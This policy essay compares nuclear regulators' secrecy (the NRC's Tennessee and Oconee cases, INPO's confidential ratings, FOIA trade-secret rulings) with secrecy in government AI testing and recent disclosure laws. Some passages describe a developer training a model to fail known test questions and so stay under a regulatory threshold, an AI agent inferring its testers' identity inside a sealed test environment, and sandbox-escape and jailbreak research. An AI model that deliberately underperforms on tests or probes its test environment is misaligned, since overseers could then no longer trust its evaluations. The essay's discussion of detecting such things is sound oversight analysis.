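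Members of Congress from both parties accepted the security concern but objected to how broadly the NRC applied it. Two Republicans, Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, wrote in a letter now in the NRC's files that the agency had withheld many documents "of no security significance". The NRC's chairman, Klein (2007), argued in his reply to their Democratic colleagues that reports on the spill described how workers handled highly enriched uranium inside the plant's high-security area. That is a fair reason to remove some passages, but Klein also conceded that the NRC had not explicitly considered the public's right to a hearing when it adopted the policy.

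In September 2007 the NRC replaced its blanket secrecy policy with the one it used for its other licensees. The new policy required the release of inspection reports, enforcement actions and performance reviews (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2007). Because the NRC already used this policy elsewhere, it could have applied a narrower rule from the start. The blanket policy had by then covered about 1,900 documents and 45 licence amendments, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007).

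The Navy's reactor office asked for the secrecy, and these papers contain no evidence that the company did. The company still benefited, because nobody could ask why it had escaped a fine. Bart Stupak, one of the Democrats who had pressed the NRC, was still waiting for a clear answer after the policy ended.

The original worry, that harmless papers could together reveal something sensitive, also has no natural limit. Almost any document might supply information that someone is missing, so an agency that applies the idea literally ends up withholding the whole file.

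### The Oconee reactors and the Jocassee dam

In Tennessee, the NRC could describe the spill without revealing the plant's defences by making a few edits. Separating safety information from security information was harder at Oconee in South Carolina, where Duke Energy runs three reactors 11 miles downstream from the Jocassee Dam.

In June 2010 the NRC sent Duke a letter requiring more than a dozen measures to make a dam failure less likely and to help the plant survive one. It kept the letter secret. *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader* (Lochbaum 2017) reported that the predicted flood was about twice the height of the plant's flood wall, and that the NRC put the chance of all three reactors melting down in such a flood at 100%. An engineer who doubted that Duke had assumed a high enough reservoir level filed a formal dissent, which the NRC also marked as security-related.

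After a tsunami caused the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, flood risk at nuclear plants became a public issue. That July Richard Perkins, an NRC risk engineer, finished a study of dams upstream of several American plants. The NRC published it in March 2012 with large parts blacked out. In September Perkins complained to the agency's Inspector General that staff had falsely invoked security. He said they might have wanted to avoid embarrassment, because the missing passages showed how long the NRC had known about the danger. HuffPost published the complaint in *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*.

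A second risk engineer soon wrote to the NRC's chairman and copied in congressional staff. Criscione (2012), in *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, pointed out that the documents stamped as security-related dealt with storms, earthquakes and flaws in the dam, and never mentioned terrorism, sabotage or intruders. Criscione argued that if the dam really was a security weakness, the government should have protected it within months of learning about it in 2006, and that keeping the documents secret did nothing to guard it.

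Criscione put the yearly chance that a typical dam of this kind would fail at 2.8 in 10,000, or about 1 in 180 over 20 years. He thought the yearly chance of core damage at Oconee was about 1 in 10,000, which is the threshold between yellow and red on the NRC's colour scale.

Criscione also wrote that the deadline for adequate flood protection had moved from November 2011 to 2016, though he had not worked on the case and warned that he might have missed documents. Delaying a requirement is a typical way for a regulator to quietly accommodate a company. If he was right about the dates, the security label hid such a delay, whatever the staff's motives.

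The NRC had a better legal argument for secrecy than its critics acknowledged. It rejected most of Criscione's FOIA appeal, though it released some further passages (NRC 2013). It relied on Exemption 7(F), which protects information whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life, and cited two court rulings on flood maps for areas below dams. A dam would be a more tempting target for a saboteur who knew that breaking it would melt three reactors.

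Other agencies may have disagreed with the redactions. The NRC's spokesman told HuffPost that it had coordinated them with the Department of Homeland Security, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates hydroelectric dams. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?* reported that Homeland Security had told the NRC that nothing in the study needed redacting. PEER, a group that supports government whistleblowers, said that all three agencies had consented to the study's release.

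The Inspector General then investigated Criscione. According to Lochbaum, the office told him to resign or face referral to the Justice Department. He stayed, and the department declined to prosecute because it found no federal offence. The NRC eventually released the information Criscione wanted made public.

It is less clear whether the plants were adequately protected. An internal NRC investigation found that they were. The Office of Special Counsel (2017), which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, judged that finding reasonable but said Criscione and other experts had raised serious concerns, including about the NRC's decision to lower its estimate of how high Oconee's flood barrier needed to be. Duke told HuffPost in 2012 that the plant was safe.

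The NRC's public copy of a filing about the Oconee nuclear plant now has the flood depths blacked out, along with their unit of measurement. Duke had applied to run the plant for another 20 years, and Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club asked for a hearing in 2021. In the filing, *Petitioners’ Reply to Oppositions by Duke Energy Corp. and NRC Staff*, the groups argued that a 2011 safety evaluation had required protection against a particular depth of flood, that Duke had never built it, and that the NRC had never withdrawn the requirement. Duke answered that the evaluation had been replaced by a 2016 assessment, in which the staff accepted Duke's later measures as an "acceptable alternative".

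These redactions date from 2024 and follow an agreement with FERC on information about critical infrastructure. In June 2025 the NRC told a FOIA requester that it must withhold anything FERC designates as such information. The NRC also blacked out parts of Criscione's old e-mail. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Extending reactor licenses under a 385 foot dam?*, the NRC made the 2011 safety evaluation secret again after releasing it to Greenpeace under FOIA. This cannot have hidden much from a saboteur, because Lochbaum had published the flood depths in 2017.

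The NRC renewed Oconee's licences in 2025 while the groups' appeal was pending, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves subsequent license renewal for Oconee*. The appeal and a dispute over the disclosure of documents came before the commissioners the following year, listed as one item in NRC voting records.

The blacked-out number would let a reader compare what the NRC demanded in 2011 with what it accepted in 2016. A saboteur could use the same number to judge how much damage the flood could do, and a neighbour could use it to judge whether the wall was high enough. Removing a few passages cannot resolve that conflict, but a less precise statement might have. The NRC could have announced in 2010 that the predicted flood was higher than the wall and given Duke's deadline for fixing the problem, without publishing a depth.

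### Saying that a finding exists

The NRC has since done something like this with security inspections. It still withholds the reports, but it publishes a cover letter for each. There it discloses whether inspectors found anything, whether the finding was green or more serious, and whether the licensee has dealt with it, but not which door or camera was at fault. Outsiders can count the findings, compare plants and ask why one keeps failing.

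Under this compromise, a reader cannot check whether a green security finding should have been white, so the cover letter does little to prevent the NRC from softening a rating. It does keep the NRC from staying silent, because the agency must publish a letter even when it would prefer not to. The equivalent for AI would be a dated notice that a tester had found a way past a named model's safeguards, including whether the developer had fixed it.

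### Test questions that models have seen

AI testers have one security problem that reactor inspectors don't. A model trained on the test questions can answer them from memory, which researchers call contamination. A valve doesn't work better because its manufacturer has read the inspection manual.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacking test has 100 questions and a model can really solve 40% of them. If its training data included 30 of the questions with their answers, it gets those 30 right from memory and solves 28 of the other 70. It scores 58%, and the tester wrongly reports a jump in ability. A developer that wants its model to look safe could instead train it to fail those 30 questions, which would lower the score to 28%. If the government steps in at 35%, it would not act on this model, even though the model's real ability is above the threshold.

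A tester can catch both tricks with a second set of equally hard questions that it never releases. If a model has memorised a share c of the public questions, scores s on the public set and scores p on the private one, then

s = c + (1 − c) × p, so c = (s − p) ÷ (1 − p).

With the first set of numbers, the share that leaked is c = (0.58 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.3. A public score well below the private one suggests the other trick.

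Testers must also hide answers from models during the test. AISI's work on cheating showed that some models search the internet for solutions, so a published answer can spoil a test even if nobody trained on it. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an AI agent in a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

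These are good reasons to keep test questions secret while the tester is still using them, but contamination is not a reason to withhold scores. Once the tester stops using the questions, it could release them, unless they contain dangerous information, as some biology questions might.

### Disclosure after a repair

Software security researchers have long handled dangerous details through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles such reports, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90. The details usually come out on time even if the maker has not finished the repair. Without a deadline, a maker could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more time.

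In 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. It fits imperfectly, because a software patch normally closes a particular hole, while training a filter against one trick may leave it open to a slightly different one. If a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. A developer also cannot remove a model's skill at hacking in 90 days, so the practice suits weaknesses in safeguards better than dangerous abilities.

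Even so, AISI publishes work on breaking safeguards. In February 2026 it described an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems. It has also released a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape from the sealed environments in which testers run them. Both publications imply that not every detail about an attack has to stay secret permanently.

A fixed deadline also makes favours to developers harder. Suppose a tester working under a 90-day rule told a developer about a weakness on March 1. The report would be due on May 30, and the tester would have to explain publishing it in August. If the tester chooses the date case by case, outsiders cannot tell whether a five-month delay was needed for the repair or was a favour to keep the weakness secret until after a product launch.

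### Publishing what a model can do

Governments have already published the kind of test results that some fear would help a foreign intelligence service choose which AI model to steal. AISI published Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results soon after Anthropic announced the model, and CAISI itself later published a score for it alongside scores for rival American models.

No known harm has come from these reports, but that is weak evidence that the danger is small, because anyone who used one to cause harm would be unlikely to say so. Developers also advertise their models' abilities themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking, which is a better reason to think the danger is small.

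Secrecy about test results matters most before a model is released. At that stage, a test result may be a rival state's only way to learn that a particular developer holds an unusually dangerous model. After release, that state can buy access and run its own tests, although not with the safeguards switched off. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic released a version of Mythos with additional guardrails the same week the press reported the instruction to CAISI. Customers could then use the model, so secrecy about its scores protected much less than it had a month earlier.

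Redaction may also become less reliable as models improve, which strengthens the case for secrecy. In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If an agent can reconstruct a dangerous tool from a partial description, removing the most sensitive paragraph of a report gives less protection than it appears to. This is a reason to be careful about publishing methods in biology, but a model's name, the date of its test and whether it passed would give an agent nothing to build from.

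The government does not apply the security argument evenly. CAISI has published security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models while companies were using the models, so that buyers could avoid them. Customers of American products face the same kind of risk, though officials may reasonably care less about protecting a Chinese company.

### Whether security covers the rules

The NRC already separates its rules on reactor attacks from the sensitive details. A public regulation, which the agency last revised after taking comments, describes the attackers a plant must be able to repel, including well-trained groups with help from an insider. The NRC withholds the details of their numbers and weapons as Safeguards Information. An AI framework could work the same way, with a public procedure and a classified threshold. The executive order classified only the benchmarking.

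*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), published in August, gave two defences of the framework's secrecy: national security, and that the document was still changing. The second is a poor reason, because the NRC often revises its inspection manual and publishes a notice each time. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Theresa Payton, who was chief information officer in the Bush White House, said nobody had a great understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

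A developer could exploit a public threshold, as the security argument predicts. But the Tennessee policy shows that mistakes can go uncorrected when outsiders cannot read the rules. The policy cut off the public's right to a hearing, an effect that the people who wrote it had not considered and that any lawyer for a local group would have noticed. Mistakes in secret AI tests could also go uncorrected. The Brennan Center notes that one of the three agencies responsible for the classified process, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has lost a third of its staff.

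Publication has support among Republicans as well as the administration's opponents. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about the reported instruction to CAISI (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it, and he welcomed the NSA's part in testing. But he asked that CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and that the administration let it publish "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers can build on open findings and that businesses can use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models. Because "to the extent possible" leaves officials free to decide what is possible, his request falls short of a rule.

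In a September 9 coalition letter to the president, signed by 28 organisations, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but insisted that it must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The groups warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing its own rules.

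The warning about capture is plausible because the secrecy was selective. Even some of the people at the White House's August preview felt they had received little guidance. Smaller developers and members of Congress could not compare the rules described there with how the administration later treated a particular model.

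## The commercial argument for keeping findings secret

The company that made a model may not want a test result published even when the result would not help an attacker. The commercial argument for secrecy is that findings may reveal trade secrets, that publicity may harm a company before it has had time to fix a fault, and that developers who give testers access voluntarily may stop if the testers publish what they find. American judges have considered the trade-secret argument for decades, and the nuclear industry has run its own confidential inspection system since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

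### What counts as a trade secret

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets. It also covers privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside the federal government.

Since 1983, the D.C. Circuit has defined "trade secret" narrowly, as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, the court applied this definition to airbags in 2001 and held that their features and performance were not trade secrets because they describe the finished product and reveal nothing about how the manufacturer makes it.

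By that reasoning, a report that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts reveals no trade secret. A developer's real secrets are its weights, its training data and methods, and the design of its filters. Testers see some of these, and a detailed account of how they beat a filter could show a rival how the filter works. But an agency can cut such passages and publish the rest. The NRC already requires reactor companies to state under oath what harm would come from publishing each passage they want withheld.

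The wider category of confidential commercial information gives companies more protection. Judges read "commercial" broadly, though a federal court held in 2013 that potential damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. In 2015 another court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme because publication could affect their business. Officials could use that ruling to hide which developers had submitted models for testing. The D.C. Circuit made this harder in 2023, when it held that the commercial consequences of disclosure cannot by themselves make information commercial.

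For Exemption 4 to apply, the agency must also have obtained the information from someone else. In 1969 the consumer group Consumers Union wanted the results of tests that the Veterans Administration had run on hearing aids. A court held that the exemption did not apply, because government staff had produced the data with their own equipment and only the hearing aids had come from outside. But in 2004 a federal appeals court allowed the Agriculture Department to withhold its inspectors' notes on the weight, colour, size, sugar and moisture of a company's raisins.

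CAISI's staff choose the questions and run the tests, so its scores look more like the hearing-aid data. A judge who preferred the raisin ruling could still treat a score as a fact about the developer's property. If a CAISI report relied heavily on the developer's own test results, the developer would have a stronger claim to keep the report private.

### The Critical Mass ruling

The leading case on information that companies volunteer was about nuclear safety. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit that every US nuclear operator belongs to. It collects accounts of equipment failures and mistakes, partly from candid comments by plant employees, and sends its analysis to the industry. INPO also gave these reports to the NRC, on condition that the NRC not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign run by Public Citizen,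 requested them under FOIA, and the NRC refused.

At that time judges treated business information as confidential if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. This test came from a 1974 case about companies running national park concessions. A trial judge ruled for the NRC in 1986 and again in 1990. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), appeal panels disagreed both times because the NRC and INPO had not produced enough evidence that disclosure would impair the reports.

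Then, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit changed the test by seven votes to four. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that companies must supply. It held that information they volunteer is confidential if they would not customarily make it public. The NRC could have demanded INPO's reports, but the judges considered only whether it had done so. INPO's defenders had twice failed to prove that publication would damage the reports, and the new test no longer required them to prove it.

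A developer that joins a voluntary programme would not necessarily have won under this rule. In *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4*, the Department of Justice (1993) advised agencies that a company can make "required" submissions inside a scheme it joined by choice. For example, a company does not have to bid for a government contract, but if it does, it must provide its prices.

### Argus Leader and the promise of privacy

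The Supreme Court replaced both tests in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each of about 321,000 shops received in food stamps every year. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the sums. After a two-day trial, a judge called the predicted harm to the retailers speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, which represents grocers, appealed instead.

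The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reports that six of the nine justices sided with the grocers and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company no longer has to show that publication would cause harm. The justices also saw no good reason to define the word differently depending on whether the information was volunteered or required.

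Justice Stephen Breyer wanted to keep a requirement of genuine economic harm. He objected that a law for examining the government's dealings with business should not fail "whenever government and business wish it so". Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the dissent in the Critical Mass case 27 years earlier, joined his opinion. Breyer's objection applies to AI testing because a tester that wanted to protect a developer could promise it privacy, and that promise would help defeat a FOIA request for what the developer had supplied.

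Agencies now work through three questions, which the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* sets out. They would probably come out as follows for information that an AI developer gives a government tester:

| Question | Voluntary agreement with a promise of privacy | Compulsory rule that announces publication |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer normally keep the information private? | Yes, for most unreleased results | Yes, for most unreleased results |
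| Did the government promise to keep it private? | Yes | No |
| Did the government give notice that it would publish? | No | Yes |
| Is the information confidential? | Yes | Probably not |

An agency's power to compel testing still matters, although the Supreme Court dropped the distinction between volunteered and required information. An agency that can demand a test can announce in advance that it will publish the results, and the developer has to submit anyway. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* concludes that a company given such notice loses its claim to confidentiality. The Supreme Court left open whether a promise of privacy is always necessary, so a developer could still challenge that reading in court.

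A tester that relies on voluntary agreements could put the same notice in them, but a developer could then refuse to sign. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the American institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, as memoranda of understanding. Outsiders cannot tell what privacy those agreements promised. The White House has already used Exemption 4 to withhold its messages about trusted partners.

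Exemption 4 permits secrecy without requiring it, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Officials could not publish such information just because they thought the public ought to know, but a rule that provides for publication would give them the authority.

### How INPO's ratings work

INPO is the best precedent for confidential review of a dangerous technology. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. INPO now has about 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry. One of its executives called it a "self-regulator" in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Its board consists of utility chief executives. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*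 says that an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry, is meant to bring in other views.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant against standards higher than the NRC's legal minimum. It records each serious gap as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to close it. It also gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which it keeps private.

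INPO cannot fine anyone or close a reactor, so the rating works through embarrassment and insurance premiums. Chief executives find out how their plants compare with those of their peers, and one who runs a weak plant has to face colleagues whose own businesses would be hurt by an accident there, as every operator's was by Three Mile Island. The reports also go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities set up to insure their property and the cost of replacing lost power. It takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

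GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that the insurers covering the industry's liability to others did not receive the reports. The insurer of the utilities' own losses did receive the information.

INPO's officials gave the GAO several reasons for secrecy. They said employees and companies would be less open if they expected publication. A utility that had to defend its reputation might aim only to meet the NRC's rules, when INPO wanted it to exceed them. The reports also focus on where a plant falls short of excellence, so a safe plant could look dangerous to readers who didn't know that was the standard. These are serious arguments. For example, a mechanic who nearly caused an accident is more likely to explain how if only other mechanics will hear about it.

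The secrecy's contribution to safety is hard to measure. Nuclear plants improved greatly during the decades when INPO rated them, but the NRC also inspected them and published its findings throughout that time.

### What INPO's secrecy cost the public

The GAO also found that in about 12 cases over two years, NRC staff dropped a public information notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC can issue these notices when a problem at one reactor could affect others, and it issued about 90 a year around 1990. One dropped notice concerned relief valves with badly set nozzles at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system and make it harder to shut a reactor down safely. Another concerned a power loss at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where a maintenance crew had put a jumper cable in the wrong place.

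The NRC's staff saw the notices as needless duplication, and for the operators they were. But without them, people living near the plants did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might be general, although the plants' own reports of each event were public. The GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already warned the industry.

INPO's work also affected the NRC's inspections. In 1982 the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to three to six, because INPO was doing something similar. Members of Congress later worried that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire without reading certain INPO reports about its safety. From August 1990 the NRC required its resident inspectors to read INPO's evaluations and check that the operator had reported any significant safety issue. But the inspectors could not keep or copy the evaluations,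 or base regulatory action on them, so an inspector could learn of a weakness from INPO without any record of it appearing in the docket.

The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, the congressmen who had asked for the review, did not want to abolish INPO. They thought its work could supplement the NRC's but feared that the NRC would treat it as a substitute. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the presidential commission on the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, reached a similar position. In *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its report, it called for more effective government oversight and a change in the oil industry's safety culture.

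The NRC and INPO remain close. The NRC's chairman spoke at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025, and the two organisations jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), on American compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The executive Gallier interviewed said INPO's work on a problem helps give the NRC confidence. That confidence becomes riskier as the NRC cuts its routine inspections, because more of the evidence about a plant's condition will be in files that outsiders cannot request.

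AISI and CAISI, like INPO, rely on cooperation and keep much of what they learn private. But AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC, which has a public docket and can shut down a plant. AI developers also compete for the same customers, so one could win business from a rival's bad rating. Utilities had little to gain from each other's bad ratings because most of them long sold electricity in separate territories.

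### Publicity before a repair

A company can reasonably object if a tester publishes a fault that the company could have fixed in a week, or a result that turns out to be wrong. A fixed period for repairs before publication answers the first objection, much as it does in software security. A right of reply would answer much of the second, because readers could see the company's evidence beside the finding. A company can also lose customers because a published finding shows that its safeguards are weak, and that loss is not unfair.

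The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that secrecy can hurt a company too. In their August letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the senators wrote that the government first cited an undisclosed national security concern and later described a narrow jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. According to the senators, the share price of a Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the suspension.

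Customers could not judge whether the flaw was minor or alarming, so they had to plan for either. The senators asked the administration how it notified companies, whether a company could submit technical evidence or appeal, and how officials distinguished an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also wanted confidential business information protected, and evidently saw no conflict between the two aims.

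### Would developers stop cooperating?

The claim that companies would withdraw from testing is the most serious commercial argument, since AISI and CAISI have no power to demand a model. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the wider protection of Exemption 4 might make some companies more willing to share information. By the same logic, less protection could make them less willing.

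The behavior of several developers so far counts against the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the testers after the public reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up with CAISI in May 2026, well over a year after those reports came out.

This evidence has limits. CAISI had issued no more reports of that kind by then, so the three new partners may have expected it to publish no more. Google's absence from the titles of AISI's reports would also fit an agreement not to publish. A developer that threatened to leave would probably make the threat in correspondence that neither body releases, so the public record cannot show whether any has. OpenAI has asked for a stronger and better-funded CAISI, but that is not a request for more publication.

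Developers have reasons to stay. CAISI describes its agreements as a way of driving voluntary product improvements, and Anthropic used the testers' findings to strengthen its filters. Suppose that testing is worth V to a developer, that the chance of a damaging public finding is q, and that such a finding would cost it H. The developer stays if

V > q × H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 20 and H is 60. A developer that puts the chance of a bad finding at 0.25 expects to lose 15, which is less than V, so it stays. One that puts the chance at 0.5 expects to lose 30, which is more than V, so it leaves. A voluntary tester that always published would therefore tend to lose the developers that most expect bad findings, whose models it most needs to test.

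The loss is smaller if people can see who has left. If customers' suspicion would cost a departing developer another 15, the second developer would lose 35 by leaving (20 in benefits and 15 in business) and 30 by staying, so it would stay. If the tester keeps its list of participants secret, a developer can leave without losing that business.

Developers could not withdraw from a compulsory system. The judges in the 1974 parks case reasoned similarly that publication would not stop the government from obtaining financial data that companies had to supply. But the judges in the Critical Mass case pointed out that the government also needs required information to be reliable. A developer under compulsion might do the bare minimum, handing over a model with its safeguards intact and making nobody available to answer questions.

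### Rules that only some companies can see

Secrecy affects competitors as well as the company that asks for it, because a secret rule can keep new rivals out. Stigler counted control over entry among the main favours that an industry seeks from the state. In August 2026, after the White House had shown its testing framework to selected companies, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller and open-source labs feared the framework would entrench closed models with "government-approved" status.

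The framework seems to leave out open-weight models. Companies working with these models did not know whether they could submit one or what submission would mean. Some people thought that companies trying to catch up would benefit from having fewer obligations, but some of the open-model companies thought that exclusion could push customers towards closed models that had passed a review. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that the government has examined, even if it knows nothing about the examination.

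Knowing the rules also saves time. Companies at the White House briefing reportedly learned that they should submit models that were nearly ready for launch. A company that knows this can finish its documents and prepare its sales during the review of up to 30 days, while one that doesn't may finish everything first and then wait. If the wait costs $2 million a day (an invented figure), missing the briefing could cost a company up to $60 million. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* similarly argues that companies that know the review's parameters can build for them and the rest have to guess.

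Keeping a company's model weights secret protects its property and does very little harm to others, since nobody needs a rival's weights to comply with the rules. Keeping the rules themselves secret protects no developer's invention and gives an advantage to the companies that officials choose to brief. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

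### What investors must be told

When a developer offers shares to the public in the United States, its offering documents must describe the main risks to the business and include the facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. No agreement with a tester can cancel this duty, and investors can sue if the company leaves out such a fact. Suppose CAISI had privately found a serious flaw in a developer's next model, which the developer expected to bring in half of next year's revenue. If the test had already delayed the launch, a warning that tests "may" delay it could mislead investors.

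The price movement the senators described suggests that government decisions about models can matter a great deal to shareholders. But securities law makes an exception for classified information, which a company may not put in its offering documents. A developer whose model crossed the government's classified threshold might therefore know that its most valuable product faced restrictions but be unable to tell the buyers of its shares why.

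Secret findings can also be worth money to those who know them. Officials, contractors and the staff of trusted partners could learn before investors that a model had failed. Trading on such knowledge is generally illegal, but enforcement depends on somebody noticing. If the tester published the finding to everyone at once, nobody would have this advantage.

Disclosure to investors is still a poor replacement for a public test report. Lawyers write the risk section to protect the company, and they need to include only what matters financially. A weak filter against biological questions could seriously endanger the public but barely affect the profits of a company that sells mostly coding tools. Developers that stay private don't publish a prospectus.

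## Rules that would put AI test findings on a public record

By December 2026, laws in California and the European Union required AI developers to publish safety documents or submit them to officials, and a New York law was about to take effect. None of these laws requires a government tester such as AISI or CAISI to publish its findings. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger testing, but the July version of one of the main bills would exempt the assessors' reports from FOIA.

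### What the laws make public

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets similar duties, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

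The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the large developers have signed, sets out how they can comply. Together these rules produce the following documents:

| Document | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Everyone, minus redactions | Any major change within 30 days |
| California: transparency report on a model | Everyone, minus redactions | By the time the model is released |
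| California: incident report | State emergency office | Within 15 days |
| California: summary of risks from models used inside the company | State emergency office | Usually every three months |
| New York: incident report | State regulators | Within 72 hours |
| EU: full model report | European AI Office | Normally by the time the model goes on sale |
| EU: summary of the model report | Everyone, if the developer judges it necessary for managing serious risks | No fixed date |

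In California a developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redaction, whereas at the NRC a company must ask the agency to withhold information and the agency decides. California's attorney general can sue the developer afterwards for up to $1 million per violation.

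The state's public records law does not cover the incident reports, so residents cannot request them. From 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly summary that shows whether incidents are becoming more common but does not name the companies whose models caused them.

California also does no testing of its own. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 therefore gives the public the developers' accounts of their own tests.

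SB 53 could still help outsiders check the government's testers, because it requires large developers to disclose in their transparency reports how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. If a developer reports that AISI tested a model on which AISI has published nothing, readers learn of an unpublished test. A developer would risk breaking the law by inventing a favourable verdict, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Those choices include how much detail the emergency office puts in its yearly summary.

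The EU gives its officials more information than California does, but gives the public less. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain under the Act. Anyone may request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. Anyone refused can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, so Europeans should at least know which models the Commission ought to be watching.

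### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. Its publication duties closely followed those in state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out that the draft could override those laws. The draft would also have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary.

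The two then sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July. Much of the process under the bill would be open. The Commerce Department would have to make its rules through public notice and comment, so a small developer could read and criticise the drafts without an invitation to a briefing. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would have to publish their frameworks and explain any major change within 30 days. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, the bill would also create a public register of these developers and require a yearly GAO report on whether the auditing industry remained independent of them.

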